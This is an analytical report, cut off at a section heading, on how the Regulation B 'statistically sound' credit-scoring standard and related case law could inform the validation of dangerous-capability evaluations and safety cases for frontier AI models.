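# The "Statistically Sound" Standard in Credit Law and What It Would Require of Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

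## Credit scores, capability evaluations and safety cases

US credit law allows two ways of deciding who gets a loan. A lender can use a formula that analysts have fitted to past repayment records, or it can use any other method, including a loan officer's judgment. A formula may use an applicant's age to predict repayment if it is an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system" as defined in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Other methods may use age this way only to a limited extent. This report calls the definition, which dates from 1977, "the statistically sound standard".

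Developers of advanced AI now face a similar decision. Before they release a model, they test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and a low result can be a reason to release it with lighter protections. The standards for relying on such a result are much less settled than those for relying on a credit score.

### How a scorecard reaches a decision

Before credit scoring, loan officers read each application and decided largely from experience. Their judgments differed, and the work was slow and costly, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). By the 1970s, most national lenders had adopted scoring.

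A scorecard is a list of questions with points for each answer. To build one, an analyst takes old accounts, separates the customers who repaid from those who defaulted, and looks for the facts on the application form that best distinguish the two groups. Answers that were more common among people who repaid earn more points. The lender adds up a new applicant's points and compares the total with a cutoff. The numbers below are invented.

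| Question | Points for each answer | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Owns 40, rents 25, other 15 | Rents | 25 |
| Years in present job | Under one 10, one to five 20, over five 35 | Three | 20 |
| Bank accounts | None 5, one 20, checking and savings 35 | Both | 35 |
| Late payments in past year | Any 0, none 45 | None | 45 |
| Total | | | 125 |

If the cutoff is 110, this applicant gets the loan. The lender sets the cutoff by weighing the profit on good loans against the losses on bad ones. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $900. Lending breaks even when nine people repay for every one who defaults, so the lender searches its records for the score at which the odds of repayment were nine to one and puts the cutoff there. In general, if *p* is the share of people at a given score who repay, *G* the gain on a good loan and *L* the loss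 on a bad one, lending is profitable when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*.

The score is hardly about the applicant as an individual. A total of 125 means that a certain share of past customers with that total repaid, and the lender assumes that the same share of new ones will. That assumption may be wrong if the old accounts came from another region, another decade or another sort of customer, and nobody could tell by reading the scorecard. Lawyers and business scholars disagreed about credit scoring from the early years of the Act. Hsia (1978), in *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, argued that scoring made lending more efficient and arguably fairer. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, warned that a points system can be objective and still let a creditor discriminate arbitrarily against individuals.

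### Why Congress let creditors score age

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, color, religion, national origin and age, and also protected people who receive public assistance or exercise their rights under consumer credit law.

No scorecard may include race, however well it might predict default in a lender's files. But a creditor may use an empirically derived system that considers age if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" under the regulator's rules and does not give an elderly applicant's age a "negative factor or value". The clause is now 15 U.S.C. 1691(b)(3). The regulator was the Federal Reserve Board in the 1976 text and is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the codified text on GovInfo.

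The clause was a compromise. The Senate had voted to let scoring systems consider age and public assistance if the systems were scientifically sound. The House bill had no such provision, but it would have let creditors favor some age groups over others. The negotiators' joint statement is in *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the file White House staff prepared for President Ford. The negotiators mainly wanted to keep scoring from putting elderly applicants at a disadvantage. They kept age, dropped public assistance, and expected a system to be "scientifically sound based on the particular creditor's actual customer experience".

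The negotiators' choice about enforcement also bears on AI. A scoring system would have to meet the Board's standards, but the negotiators did not intend the Board to approve each system. A lender would check its own scorecard against a public standard and answer for the result later, possibly in a lawsuit, where an individual applicant could win actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

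Ford signed the bill on March 23, 1976, and the new grounds took effect a year later. During that year, the Board had to decide what "statistically sound" meant. It settled on four criteria. Under Regulation B, any method that does not meet them is a "judgmental system".

### What a capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some evaluations test the model alone, for example by counting how many break-in exercises it completes on practice networks. Others test people. Half the participants attempt a task with the model and half without it, and the difference between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift".

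An evaluation's result matters because of what the developer has promised to do about it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* presents evaluations as a way to inform decisions about training, securing and deploying models. It also describes a practice in which developers set capability thresholds in advance, specify protections for each, and are ready to pause if those protections are missing. Like a lender's cutoff, a capability threshold determines what happens next, because it is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

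OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The levels may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules in August.

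A lender's cutoff is a number. OpenAI's threshold is a description, and someone has to judge which test scores amount to it.

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared elements an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten, and attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A tester who allows only one attempt will therefore usually record a failure on a task that an attacker who tries 20 times will usually complete.

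### From a test result to a safety case

An evaluation result does not by itself show that a model is safe to release. Someone has to argue from the result to that conclusion, increasingly in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) brought the term over from aviation and nuclear power. It defines a safety case as a report that argues in an organized way, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that the argument must be defensible.

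The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. Here is one for a hypothetical model and a test of 30 tasks:

1. To help an unskilled attacker break into a well-protected company network, a model must be able to complete tasks of a certain kind, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw.
2. The 30 tasks in the test are a fair sample of that kind, and none is harder than a real attack would require.
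3. The testers drew out performance about as good as any attacker could.
4. The model completed none of the tasks.
5. Neither the model nor the tools around it will change in ways that matter during its use.

Therefore the model, in this use, cannot give an unskilled attacker the ability to break into such a network.

Only the fourth premise is a test result. The others are claims about the test, the testers and the future, and the conclusion no longer follows if any of them is false. For example, a model's failure at the exercises is strong evidence of inability if they are easier than a real attack, but little evidence if they are harder.

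Developers can also argue that safeguards such as containment, monitoring or refusals keep the model from doing harm even if it is capable of it. This is the only argument OpenAI can make about Astra and cyberattacks, because it has already concluded that the model has that capability.

OpenAI has begun to write safety cases into its own procedures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behavior.

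The review procedure is more concrete than the north star. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜淑情, a second team member writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. OpenAI is also to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

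In November OpenAI extended staged review to a model's whole life cycle in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that both the model and its safeguards now undergo a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before it is released to outside users. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The outcome of each review therefore depends on what evidence the standard requires.

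### Validity and uncertainty

Validation means checking, on suitable data, that a score or test supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Psychologists and statisticians use a few terms for the ways a score or test can fail to do so.

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it claims to measure. A multiple-choice exam in virology, for example, is a poor measure of laboratory skill if people can pass it from reading alone.

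A test has criterion validity to the degree that its scores predict the real outcome of interest. For credit scores, that outcome is default. The Federal Reserve Board took the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people from June 2003, compared their scores with their records 18 months later, and found that people with lower scores were more likely to default. No such records exist for the gravest harms from AI. Evaluators have to use practice networks and harmless laboratory tasks instead, so they rely more on construct validity.

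Even a valid test samples only some of the tasks or people that matter, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty as a range. The method behind a 95 percent interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated samples. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a random sample, the 95 percent upper limit on its true success rate is still about 10 percent, because a model that succeeded one time in ten would fail all 30 about 4 percent of the time. Failing every sampled task therefore supports the claim that the model seldom succeeds, which is weaker than an inability argument's claim that it cannot succeed.

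A difference between two groups is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would rarely arise by chance when the groups are alike. The usual limit is 5 percent of the time. If 15 of 100 low-scoring borrowers default and 4 of 100 high-scoring borrowers do, the difference is significant, because chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 1 percent of the time.

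Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. If a model doubles novices' success rate at a task from 10 to 20 percent, a trial with 40 people in each group would detect the difference at most about a quarter of the time, and would usually find no significant difference. Raising the chance of detection to 80 percent would take roughly 200 people per group.

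Thin evidence therefore hurts a creditor but helps a developer. A creditor with too few accounts cannot show that its scorecard separates good risks from bad, so it is not allowed to score age. A developer with too few tasks, too few participants or half-hearted elicitation finds little sign of danger, which makes its inability argument look stronger. Yet both the score and the evaluation are used to justify decisions with serious consequences for people who had no part in designing the test. That raises the question of what proof of validity the law should require before anyone relies on them.

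## The definition in Regulation B, from 1977 to 2026

For credit scores, the answer takes up about a hundred words of Regulation B. They are in section 1002.2(p) of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the version now in force. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.) Under that section, a credit scoring system is one that evaluates applicants mechanically, using key facts about them and about the transaction. It is statistically sound only if it meets four criteria:

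1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, or samples of them, from a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its developers built it to evaluate applicants in light of the legitimate business interests of the creditor that uses it.
3. They developed and validated it using "accepted statistical principles and methodology".
4. The creditor revalidates it periodically and makes whatever adjustments it needs to go on predicting well.

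### What the criteria demand

A rule requiring lenders to compare good customers with bad ones is useful, even if the comparison may sound obvious. A lender that studied only its good customers might notice that nine in ten had a bank account and award points for having one, without learning that nine in ten defaulters had one too.

A harder problem is that a lender learns who repays only from the people it accepted. Suppose its loan officers turned away almost everyone who had been in their job for less than a year. The few they accepted probably had other strengths, such as large savings, so the lender's files will make a short time in a job look safer than it is. Analysts can estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, but the estimates rest on assumptions that the files alone cannot confirm. The criterion covers applicants, not just borrowers,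 but lets the lender choose the method.

The regulation doesn't say how many years a "reasonable" period is either. Loans made last month haven't had time to go bad, and loans made 15 years ago were made in a different economy, so the lender has to choose loans from some time in between and be ready to defend that choice.

The requirement about business interests concerns the purpose a score was built for. A model that predicts who will answer a credit card advertisement may be statistically excellent, but on a plain reading it would not qualify, because it was not built to judge who will repay. Otherwise, the creditor has fairly wide discretion. Its legitimate interests include reducing both bad debts and operating expenses "in accordance with the creditor's business judgment", so it can choose a cheaper scorecard over a slightly more accurate one.

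The phrase "accepted statistical principles" leaves most of the standard's content to statisticians, who would normally expect a lender to test the scorecard on accounts not used to build it. With enough questions on the application form, an analyst can nearly always find a combination of answers that happens to separate good accounts from bad in one file, but the pattern may vanish in the next. The regulation does not name testing on separate accounts or any other check, and it sets no minimum performance for a scorecard.

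### The own-data rule

Many creditors buy a scorecard from a vendor or develop one from records that several lenders have pooled. Regulation B allows both, but a creditor that cannot validate the system on its own credit experience during development must do so once it has enough experience. This report calls that condition the own-data rule. A system that fails this validation is no longer statistically sound "for that creditor".

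Because of those last three words, the same scorecard can be sound for one lender and unsound for another. A vendor might build a scorecard from the records of large national lenders and sell it to a credit union whose members are mostly young renters in a mining town. It may predict well for the national lenders and badly for the credit union. Congress's negotiators considered this in 1976, when they wrote that they expected soundness to rest on the particular creditor's actual customers.

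The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* gives more detail. It has some legal force, because a creditor that follows it in good faith has a defense against civil liability. Under the commentary, a system built on pooled data can qualify if it meets the four criteria, but each creditor is responsible for validating and revalidating the system on its own data when that data becomes available. The Board added the comment on pooled data in 1995, in a notice now on GovInfo.

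Neither the regulation nor the commentary defines "sufficient" experience. The number of accounts matters less than the number of defaults. Suppose a new lender has 45 good accounts and 5 bad ones, and 9 of the good accounts (20 percent) and 3 of the bad ones (60 percent) score below its cutoff. If the scores were unrelated to repayment, chance would put at least three of the five bad accounts below the cutoff about 8 percent of the time, so the lender cannot yet tell whether the scorecard works.

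Meanwhile, the creditor may continue to score age. The own-data rule lets a new creditor rely on other lenders' experience and sets no date on which that ends. This is generous but hard to avoid, because requiring a creditor's own data from the first day would bar every new lender from scoring age, including those that had bought a good scorecard.

### What the Board cut in 1985

The original wording, in the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1977), was more specific. It required validation to show that a system "separates creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants at a statistically significant rate". The Board dropped those words in 1985.

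| | 1977 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Mainly points, or comparable weights, for key attributes | Any mechanical evaluation based on key attributes |
| Data | All the creditor's applicants, or a sample from its files that follows appropriate sampling principles | Creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, or sample groups of them |
| Result of validation | Statistically significant separation of good and bad applicants | No stated result; development and validation must follow accepted statistical principles |
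| Revalidation | Periodic, with adjustments as necessary | The same |
| Bought systems | Creditor must find significant separation on its own accounts once it has enough | Creditor must validate on its own accounts once it has enough |

In a March 1985 proposal, the Board explained that the 1977 wording seemed to limit the definition to systems that allocate points or weights. The Board wanted to include any system built on acceptable statistical principles, and gave decision trees as an example. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent the proposal to banks in its district in *Request for public comment on Regulation B* (1985).

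A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions. The first might be whether an applicant has paid late in the past year. For applicants who haven't, the next might be how long they have held their present job, and for those who have, how much they have in savings. Each applicant ends up in a group with a known default rate rather than with a point total. There was no good reason to let lenders use age in a points system but not in a tree that predicted just as well.

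That explains the change in the first row of the table, but not why the Board removed the requirement of significance, since a tree can separate good and bad applicants at a statistically significant rate as easily as a scorecard can. The Board gave no separate reason for the removal in the proposal. It described the remaining revisions to the definition as conforming and technical, with "no substantive change".

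The Board said it was leaving the major provisions virtually unchanged, and there are fair reasons to believe it. The proposal was part of a project to simplify all the Board's regulations, and it shortened this one by about a sixth. Creditors had told the Board that the requirements were manageable, and civil rights and consumer advocates opposed any weakening of the Act's protections. If so, statistical significance is still part of the standard, because no competent statistician would call a scorecard validated if its results could easily be due to chance.

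The wording supports that reading less well. The Board promised only that systems which met the old definition would continue to qualify, which leaves open whether systems that failed it could now qualify. It moved a good deal of other material from the regulation into the staff commentary, but today's commentary on the definition does not mention statistical significance. In 1977 the own-data rule referred creditors to the significance requirement by paragraph number, so it was clear what failing meant. The current rule still takes away the status of a system that "fails this validity test", but the regulation no longer specifies a test.

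The Board's change made the definition more durable. Lenders have since adopted methods that few would have considered in 1985, and the definition presumably covers a neural network as well as a decision tree, provided its developers validate it properly. But the change also removed a requirement that an outsider could check. Under the earlier definition, an applicant's lawyer with access to the lender's files could have hired a statistician to test whether the separation was significant. Experts can more easily disagree about whether a lender followed "accepted" principles.

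### Significant and nearly useless

The two invented lenders below help show how much protection the old wording gave. Both have nine good accounts for every bad one, but the second has a hundred times as many accounts and a much worse scorecard.

| | Small lender | Large lender |
|---|---|---|
| Good accounts | 900 | 90,000 |
| Bad accounts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Good accounts below the cutoff | 20% | 20% |
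| Bad accounts below the cutoff | 60% | 22% |
| *z* | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Default rate above the cutoff | 5.3% | 9.8% |

The usual test divides the gap between the two percentages by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

*z* = (*b* − *g*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *b* and *g* are the shares of bad and good accounts below the cutoff, *p* is the share of all accounts below it, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of good and bad accounts. For the small lender, *p* is 0.24, the expected variation is about 0.045, and the gap of 0.40 is 8.9 times that. A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

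Both scorecards pass easily, but the large lender's is close to worthless. Without any scorecard, 10 percent of its borrowers would default. Using the scorecard to turn away a fifth of its applicants lowers that to 9.8 percent. If a good loan earns $100 and a bad one costs $900, as in the earlier example, both lenders would break even by lending to everyone, so any profit comes from the scorecard. The small lender makes $36 per applicant and the large one makes $1.80.

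The large lender passes because *z* depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With the same gap and a hundred times as many accounts, *z* is ten times as large. A significance test can therefore catch a creditor that has too little evidence, like the new lender with five bad accounts, but a creditor with enough records can pass it with almost any scorecard slightly better than chance.

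One better measure of usefulness is the gap itself, which is 40 percentage points for the small lender and 2 for the large one. Scorecard builders often report the widest gap at any cutoff, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. An analyst who applied accepted principles conscientiously would check such a measure and reject the large lender's scorecard, which would have met the 1977 separation requirement. The 1985 wording therefore allowed a better test than the old one but did not require it. Anyone adapting the standard to another field could require both a result too large to attribute to chance and a difference large enough to matter for the decision.

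### How often, and how, to check again

A scorecard that was sound when it was built may become unsound as the economy, the lender's products and its applicants change. The regulation has always required periodic revalidation but has never set an interval. According to the CFPB, creditors must revalidate often enough to keep meeting "recognized professional statistical standards for statistical soundness", which again leaves the decision to the profession.

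The commentary gives two examples of how to check. A creditor can calculate the delinquency rate for each range of scores to see whether people with high scores still pay on time more often than people with low ones. Or it can compare recent applicants with the validation population to see whether the mix has changed.

The CFPB names no formula for comparing the two populations. Lenders commonly use the population stability index, or PSI:

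PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

where *eᵢ* is the share of applicants in score band *i* at validation and *aᵢ* is the share now. In this invented case, the lender drew five bands so that each held a fifth of its applicants, and applicants have since drifted toward the lower scores.

| Score band | At validation | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
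| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Highest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | | | 0.135 |

By a common rule of thumb, a total under 0.1 means little has changed and one over 0.25 means a major shift, so 0.135 is a reason to look further. It does not prove that the scorecard has failed, because people in each band may still default at the same rate as before. In that case, the scorecard works as well as it did and the lender has riskier applicants.

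The index can also miss a real problem. If a recession doubled default rates in every band but left the mix of applicants unchanged, the PSI would be zero. At the old cutoff, however, one borrower in five would default instead of one in ten, and the lender would lose money on those loans as a group. Delinquency rates would reveal this, but only after months or years, whereas a lender can calculate the PSI as soon as the applications arrive. The CFPB offers the two checks as alternatives, but a careful lender would do both.

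If the analysis indicates that the system no longer predicts risk soundly, the creditor must adjust it until it does.

### What a creditor loses by failing

A creditor may still use a scoring system that fails the standard, but the regulation treats it as a judgmental system. A computer model that has failed validation is therefore in the same legal category as a loan officer's own judgment.

The difference is in how the creditor may use age. According to BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, a guide for bank staff, the definition matters only for this question, and a creditor whose system ignores age need not meet it. A lender can therefore use an unvalidated scorecard without breaking this part of the regulation, as long as the scorecard leaves out age. Any pressure to validate it has to come from the lender's own losses or from bank examiners.

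In a judgmental system, a creditor may consider age only case by case, and only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", meaning some other fact about the applicant that has a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. It may not turn someone down for being 60, but it may consider whether an applicant who is about to retire will have enough income to repay the whole loan. It may also refuse an elderly applicant a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down, because the loan is likely to outlast the borrower and selling the house might not cover the debt and the costs. The same person might qualify with a larger down payment and a shorter term. The Federal Reserve Board used these examples in 1977, and they are still in the commentary.

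A creditor with a statistically sound system can skip this individual inquiry and give points for age directly. It may count youth against an applicant, but it may not give a "negative factor or value" to the age of an applicant who is 62 or older, whatever its evidence shows. Suppose its scorecard gives 5 points to applicants under 30, 15 to those from 30 to 44, and 25 to those from 45 to 61. Applicants who are 62 or older must then get at least 25, even if the creditor's records show that they default as often as people in their twenties. If the records justify 30 points, the creditor must give them 30.

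Some lenders use separate scorecards for different age groups, which could be a way around the limit. The CFPB allows one card for applicants in their twenties and younger and a second for everyone else. Because the second card covers such a wide age range, the CFPB does not treat the system as scoring age. A lender that puts elderly applicants on a card with a narrower age range is scoring age, and must ensure that the card does not disadvantage them as a class.

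Many lenders combine a score with a person's review. The scoring part keeps its status if a loan officer then looks at the applicant's cash flow or credit report, but the officer may consider age only under the rules for judgmental systems. Validating the score shows less about the quality of the lender's decisions as the lender relies more on the officer.

A creditor that keeps scoring age after its system has failed is breaking the law. Under the 1977 regulation, punitive damages in a class action could reach $500,000 or 1 percent of the creditor's net worth, whichever was less. But the creditor validates its own system, so it is usually the first to know when it has failed, and for a while it may be the only one who knows.

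### Income that lenders may not judge by statistics

A creditor with a validated scoring system may score age, but no other characteristic on which the Act prohibits discrimination. Regulation B also forbids some uses of group statistics, however good the statistics are. Since 1977, for example, it has barred creditors from using aggregate statistics about the likelihood that a group of people will have children and lose income as a result.

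The Board took a similar position on income in a 1982 interpretation. In 1985 its staff proposed a commentary that incorporated existing Board interpretations, and the commentary contains the rule today. The rule covers income from part-time work, alimony, child support, separate maintenance, retirement benefits and public assistance. A creditor must judge the reliability of such income from the applicant's actual circumstances and may not use "statistical measures derived from a group".

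A lender may not count only 70 percent of every applicant's alimony because its records show that alimony stops early in three cases out of ten, even though that estimate might be very accurate over thousands of loans. It can ask whether a particular applicant has a court decree, how long and how regularly the payments have arrived, and whether the former spouse has good credit. If it does not want to make those inquiries, it must treat the alimony as reliable. It can also score the total income that each applicant states, without evaluating any of it, or leave income out entirely.

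This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the regulation. A scorecard consists entirely of statistical measures derived from a group, and a lender may apply them to an applicant's housing, job and bank accounts without asking about the applicant's actual circumstances. No statistical principle justifies treating alimony differently from time in a job. The Board was willing to accept somewhat less accurate predictions to protect people whose income lenders had often discounted, many of them women or retired. Statistical soundness is thus a condition for using certain evidence, but lawmakers can still decide that some uses of sound evidence are unfair.

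### The definition after July 2026

When the CFPB took over most of Regulation B in 2011, it kept the four criteria and made no substantive changes. The Board still writes the rules for certain car dealers and keeps its own version of the regulation for them. The criteria and the own-data rule in that version, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), are the same as the CFPB's.

The second change was larger. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of April 22, removed the effects test, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and tightened the conditions for special credit programs run by for-profit lenders. It did not change the text of the definition.

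The CFPB reissued the commentary on the definition with one substantive change. It removed a warning to creditors that neutral factors in a scoring system could face a challenge under the effects test, even if the system qualified as statistically sound. It kept the statements that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and that unequal treatment could occur where someone uses discretion alongside the score. The comments on revalidation and pooled data still apply.

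The amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair housing groups and two firms had sued in May to overturn them. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The four criteria are not in dispute, but the warning about the effects test may return to the commentary if the plaintiffs win.

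## How courts examined scoring and testing: Cherry v. Amoco Oil and Albemarle Paper v. Moody

Regulation B leaves it to statisticians to decide what "accepted statistical principles" are. Judges would normally settle disputes over such a phrase case by case, but they have had few chances to do so. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia remarked on "relatively little judicial interpretation of the Act". In 1985, eight years after the definition took effect, the Federal Reserve Board called litigation under the whole Act "quite limited".

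Cherry v. Amoco Oil involved a computerized scoring system, but the court did not consider whether the system met the four criteria. The plaintiff alleged race discrimination, and the criteria matter only to creditors that score age. The two government suits described below do not depend on the criteria either. Lawsuits over the criteria are also hard to bring. A rejected applicant gets a letter with a reason or two, while the lender keeps the scorecard and the repayment records, and a statistician may charge more than the credit was worth.

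Courts have looked more closely at the related question of what a company must prove when it relies on a score or test that screens out one group more than another. The fullest answer here comes from Albemarle, a case about hiring tests at a paper mill, but Cherry's suit against Amoco shows how the question arises in credit.

### Amoco's zip codes

Amoco's computer scored each application for a gasoline credit card on 38 factors, including income, occupation and the company's past experience with customers in the applicant's zip code. Applicants with a passing total got a card, and the rest got a rejection letter. Amoco rated zip codes from 1 to 5, with low ratings for areas where late payment had been a problem. A 3 had no effect, while a 1 or a 2 counted against the applicant. No zip code in Atlanta had a 5 and only one had a 4, so almost no applicant in the city could benefit from this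 factor.

Cherry, a white woman, lived in a mostly non-white area with a rating of 1. Amoco denied her a card and gave as one reason its "previous credit experience in your immediate geographical area". Nobody disputed that she would have gotten the card if her area had been rated 3 and the rest of her application had been the same. She sued, arguing that the ratings discriminated against Black neighborhoods and that this had harmed her as a resident of one.

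Cherry's own application was good evidence that the zip code ratings mattered, but not that they hurt Black applicants more than white ones. To show that, she called a sociologist. Her lawyer had given him a list of the Atlanta zip codes rated 1 or 2, with the share of applications Amoco accepted in each. He estimated the non-white share of each area's population from the 1970 census and plotted it against the acceptance rate. Amoco accepted a smaller share of applications from areas with a higher proportion of non-white residents, and the correlation was significant.

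The court rejected this evidence for two reasons. One was that an area's acceptance rate reflects all 38 factors. If people in mostly Black areas had lower incomes or shorter job histories on average, the same pattern would have appeared even if Amoco had never looked at a zip code. The court did not mention that the choice of areas made this problem worse. Every zip code on the list was rated 1 or 2, so the rating hardly varied, and large differences in acceptance rates probably came from something else.

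The other reason was that the sociologist had no realistic pool of applicants and used everyone who lived in an area as a stand-in for the people who applied for a card there. Suppose an area is 80 percent Black, but 60 of the 100 people who apply from it are white, and Amoco rejects 50 of those 60 and nobody else. The scattergram would show a mostly Black area with a high rejection rate.

Cherry could hardly have offered much better evidence. The usual method compares a group's share of applicants with its share of those accepted, but the Act barred creditors from asking about race except on loans secured by homes, so Amoco did not have those numbers either.

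The court then examined the map for itself and saw no distinct racial pattern. Most of the low-rated areas were mostly white, and 60 percent of their residents were white. These figures are weak evidence against a disparity, which depends on the share of each group that lives in a low-rated area. The other 40 percent of residents were Black. If Black people made up a quarter of the wider area's population, for example, they were twice as likely as white people to live in a low-rated zip code.

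The judge seems to have seen the difficulty, because she described a better test. Among people whose incomes would qualify them for a card, it would compare the share of Black people who lived in low-rated areas with the share of white people who did. In a segregated city, well-paid Black families might have to live in low-rated areas that well-paid white families could avoid. The court did not have the data to run this test, but it knew that Amoco had given a rating of 2 to Buckhead and Ansley Park, which were well-off and mostly white, and it entered judgment for Amoco.

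### What Amoco would have had to prove

If Cherry had shown an unequal effect, Amoco would have had to show that the zip code ratings made its system "more predictive than it would be otherwise". The Georgia court did not explain how a creditor could do that. Regulation B, by contrast, requires creditors to validate the system as a whole, so a scorecard with 37 good questions and one useless one could easily meet its four criteria.

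To show that the zip code ratings improved its predictions, Amoco would need to compare two scorecards, one with the ratings and one without. Showing that people in low-rated zip codes paid late more often would not be enough, because income and job history might already account for that. Amoco's analysts would need to refit the scorecard without the ratings, so that the other 37 factors could predict as much of the late payment as they could. Deleting the zip code points without refitting would make the ratings look more valuable than they were. The analysts would then test both scorecards on accounts they had not used to build either one. In this invented result, both scorecards turn away the same number of people.

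| Out of 10,000 accounts | Without zip codes | With zip codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts below the cutoff | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Bad accounts below the cutoff, of 1,000 | 580 | 600 |
| Good accounts below the cutoff, of 9,000 | 1,820 | 1,800 |
| Default rate above the cutoff | 5.5% | 5.3% |

The scorecard with zip codes catches 20 more bad accounts. To see whether that could be luck, an analyst would set aside the bad accounts on which the two versions agree. Suppose 50 of the rest fall below the cutoff only with zip codes, and 30 only without them. If the ratings added nothing, each of these 80 accounts would be equally likely to fall on either side, and McNemar's test, the standard one for paired results like these, gives

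*z* = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) = 2.2

which is significant at the 5 percent level. The benefit is still small. With the earlier figures of $100 earned on a good loan and $900 lost on a bad one, replacing 20 bad borrowers with 20 good ones is worth $20,000, or $2 per applicant. Read literally, the court's wording would let Amoco win on that evidence, since any real improvement makes a system more predictive. The judge never had to decide whether $2 per applicant was a good enough reason to turn people away because of where they lived.

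An AI developer that credits a filter with keeping a model safe must likewise prove that the filter has that effect. It needs results with and without the filter, because a low score for the whole system could have other causes.

### Why credit law borrowed from hiring

The idea of shifting the burden of proof to the company came from employment law. From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, citing two Supreme Court decisions on hiring, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* and *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reprints the statement in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The Senate and House committee reports on the 1976 amendments had also assumed an effects test for credit.

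Hiring tests resemble scorecards partly because an employer, like a lender, never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The judge in *Cherry* added a reason for an effects test that is specific to lending. Creditors seldom say they are rejecting someone because of race, and a company that never meets its customers is more likely to discriminate unintentionally. She assumed that without an effects test, the Act would help only the rare applicant whose creditor stated a forbidden reason.

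*Griggs*, decided in 1971, concerned a power company that required a high school diploma for jobs at a generating plant. The requirement excluded a much higher percentage of Black applicants than of white applicants. The Supreme Court held unanimously that it did not matter whether the company had meant to discriminate. An employer had to show that a requirement with such results bore "a manifest relationship to the employment in question".

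Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the order of proof in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The complainants must first show that a test selects applicants in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the applicant pool. If they do, the employer must prove that the test is related to the job. If the employer succeeds, the complainants may still show that another test would serve the employer's legitimate interests with a less unequal effect. Congress wrote the burdens of proof into statute in 1991.

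Cherry never got far enough for Amoco to have to prove anything. Albemarle did have to, and it produced a validation study.

### The study at the paper mill

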